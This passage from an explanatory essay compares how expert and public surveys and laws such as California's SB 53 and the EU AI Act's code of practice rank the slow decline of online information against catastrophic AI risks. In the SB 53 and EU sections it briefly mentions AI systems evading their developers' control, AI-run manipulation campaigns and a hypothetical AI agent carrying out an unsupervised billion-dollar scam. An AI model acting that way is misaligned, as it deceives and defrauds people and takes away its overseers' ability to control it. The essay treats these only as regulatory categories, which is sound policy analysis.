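| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

Respondents rate how severe the impact of each risk is likely to be over two years and over ten. Misinformation and AI are 28 places apart in the two-year ranking but only one place apart in the ten-year ranking, so quoting only the first could make AI look like a trivial danger beside misinformation.

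The two categories don't match gradual information loss and catastrophic AI risk either. The first covers persistent false information, whether or not AI produced it. The second covers any negative consequences of AI for people, businesses, economies or ecosystems, so it includes lost jobs as well as catastrophes. Some false information is a consequence of AI, so a respondent could have counted it under both.

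In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73% for AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

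The median researcher in the same survey gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. These answers are compatible because people can be concerned about a harm for being likely, severe, neglected or already under way. But they show that ranking harms by concern is different from ranking them by expected harm. A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among people alive today, and deepfakes seem unlikely to match that.

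A third survey compares information harms only with one another. *The Verification Crisis* reported the first 21 responses, and *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) covers 54 experts, 11.9% of the 454 invited, who answered between July 2025 and March 2026. On a scale from 1 to 7, video deepfakes received the highest average threat rating, 6.19. Rankings varied by subject. AI-generated text ranked first for health at 5.80, with video last at 5.13, and fake audio ranked first for finance.

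In that survey, 78% chose election interference through deepfake video as a top urgent risk, as did 90.5% of the first 21 experts. Comparing these figures with the 21.6% for loss of consensus reality in the Delphi study is misleading, because the disinformation experts weren't choosing between deepfakes and weapons. The top of their scale was a severe threat to the integrity of information, with no mention of deaths. Some respondents in *The Verification Crisis* also thought that people no longer believing in truth at all was a greater danger than any single fake video. That concern is closer to the gradual loss of information quality than the top-ranked deepfake risk is.

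Some rankings separate how bad a harm would be from how much we know about it, a difference that a single rating for "concern" would hide. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses evidence and severity separately for each group of risks. It describes the potential consequences of catastrophic and existential risks as severe but notes that the evidence comes mainly from tests of AI capabilities and from expert opinion. For misuse and crime, it reports that harm is already substantial and that the number of incidents is rising rapidly.

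### What the public worries about

The public tends to worry about bad information at least as much as AI experts worry about other dangers, but pollsters rarely ask people to choose between this slow harm and a catastrophe. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 66% of American adults and 70% of AI experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. The similar figures suggest that the public's worry doesn't come only from unfamiliarity with the technology.

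In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans surveyed were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. The figure is lower than Pew's, even though it includes people who were only somewhat concerned. But the surveys took place at different times, and the wording matters a great deal. Someone might think extinction is far worse than an inaccurate answer and still be less concerned about it because it seems very unlikely.

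To find out which harm people consider worse, pollsters would have to ask them to assume that both had happened. Hoes and Gilardi came close by asking about impact separately from likelihood.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

Laws also rank harms, because lawmakers have to decide which ones developers must look for and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

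- expert-level help with making or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, by an AI system without meaningful human oversight;
- an AI system that evades the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are much lower than those in the Delphi study, at $1 billion instead of $100 billion and 50 people instead of a million. The slow decline of the web still would not qualify, because the harm must come from a single incident. In the earlier invented example, bad information killed 100,000 people over twenty years, but no single incident caused those deaths, so lowering the threshold further would not make them count. Millions of false web pages that together cost readers more than $1 billion would not qualify either. Some sudden information harms could, because the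 definition of theft includes theft by false pretences. For example, an AI agent that stole more than $1 billion in one unsupervised scam would meet the law's definition.

The law also excludes risks from information a model provides if people can already find it in a similar form elsewhere. This mainly affects the argument about weapons, since a developer is not responsible for instructions that are already public. But it also illustrates how little the law addresses the overall quality of public information.

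The European Union starts from a broader definition. Under the AI Act, systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models include significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths. Developers can sign the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

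Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four risks that is mainly about information. It covers strategic attempts to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This would include a propaganda campaign run by AI agents, but not a flood of badly written health pages, because those aren't a strategic attempt to change readers' beliefs or behaviour.

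Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include risks to freedom of expression and information, risks to democratic processes, and risks from false content. A developer could therefore decide that its model poses a systemic risk by making the web worse, but it would have to identify that risk itself.

| Rule | Information harms it covers | Where the slow decline falls |
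|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frauds or thefts by an AI system acting without oversight | Outside the definition, which requires a single incident |
| EU code, four named risks | Strategic manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers | Outside, unless someone is manipulating people |
| EU code, other systemic risks | False content and harm to democracy or access to information | Possibly inside, if the developer identifies it |

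California has a separate law on labelling AI-generated content, and the AI Act has its own article on labels, so the table does not show that lawmakers consider the slow harm unimportant. SB 53 regulates AI developers, who can test whether a model helps with weapons much more easily than they can measure its contribution to the decline of the web.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from their services, including effects on public debate and elections. The law could require a search engine to act if it ranked misleading pages above reliable ones, even if no AI developer had to treat the problem as a catastrophic risk.
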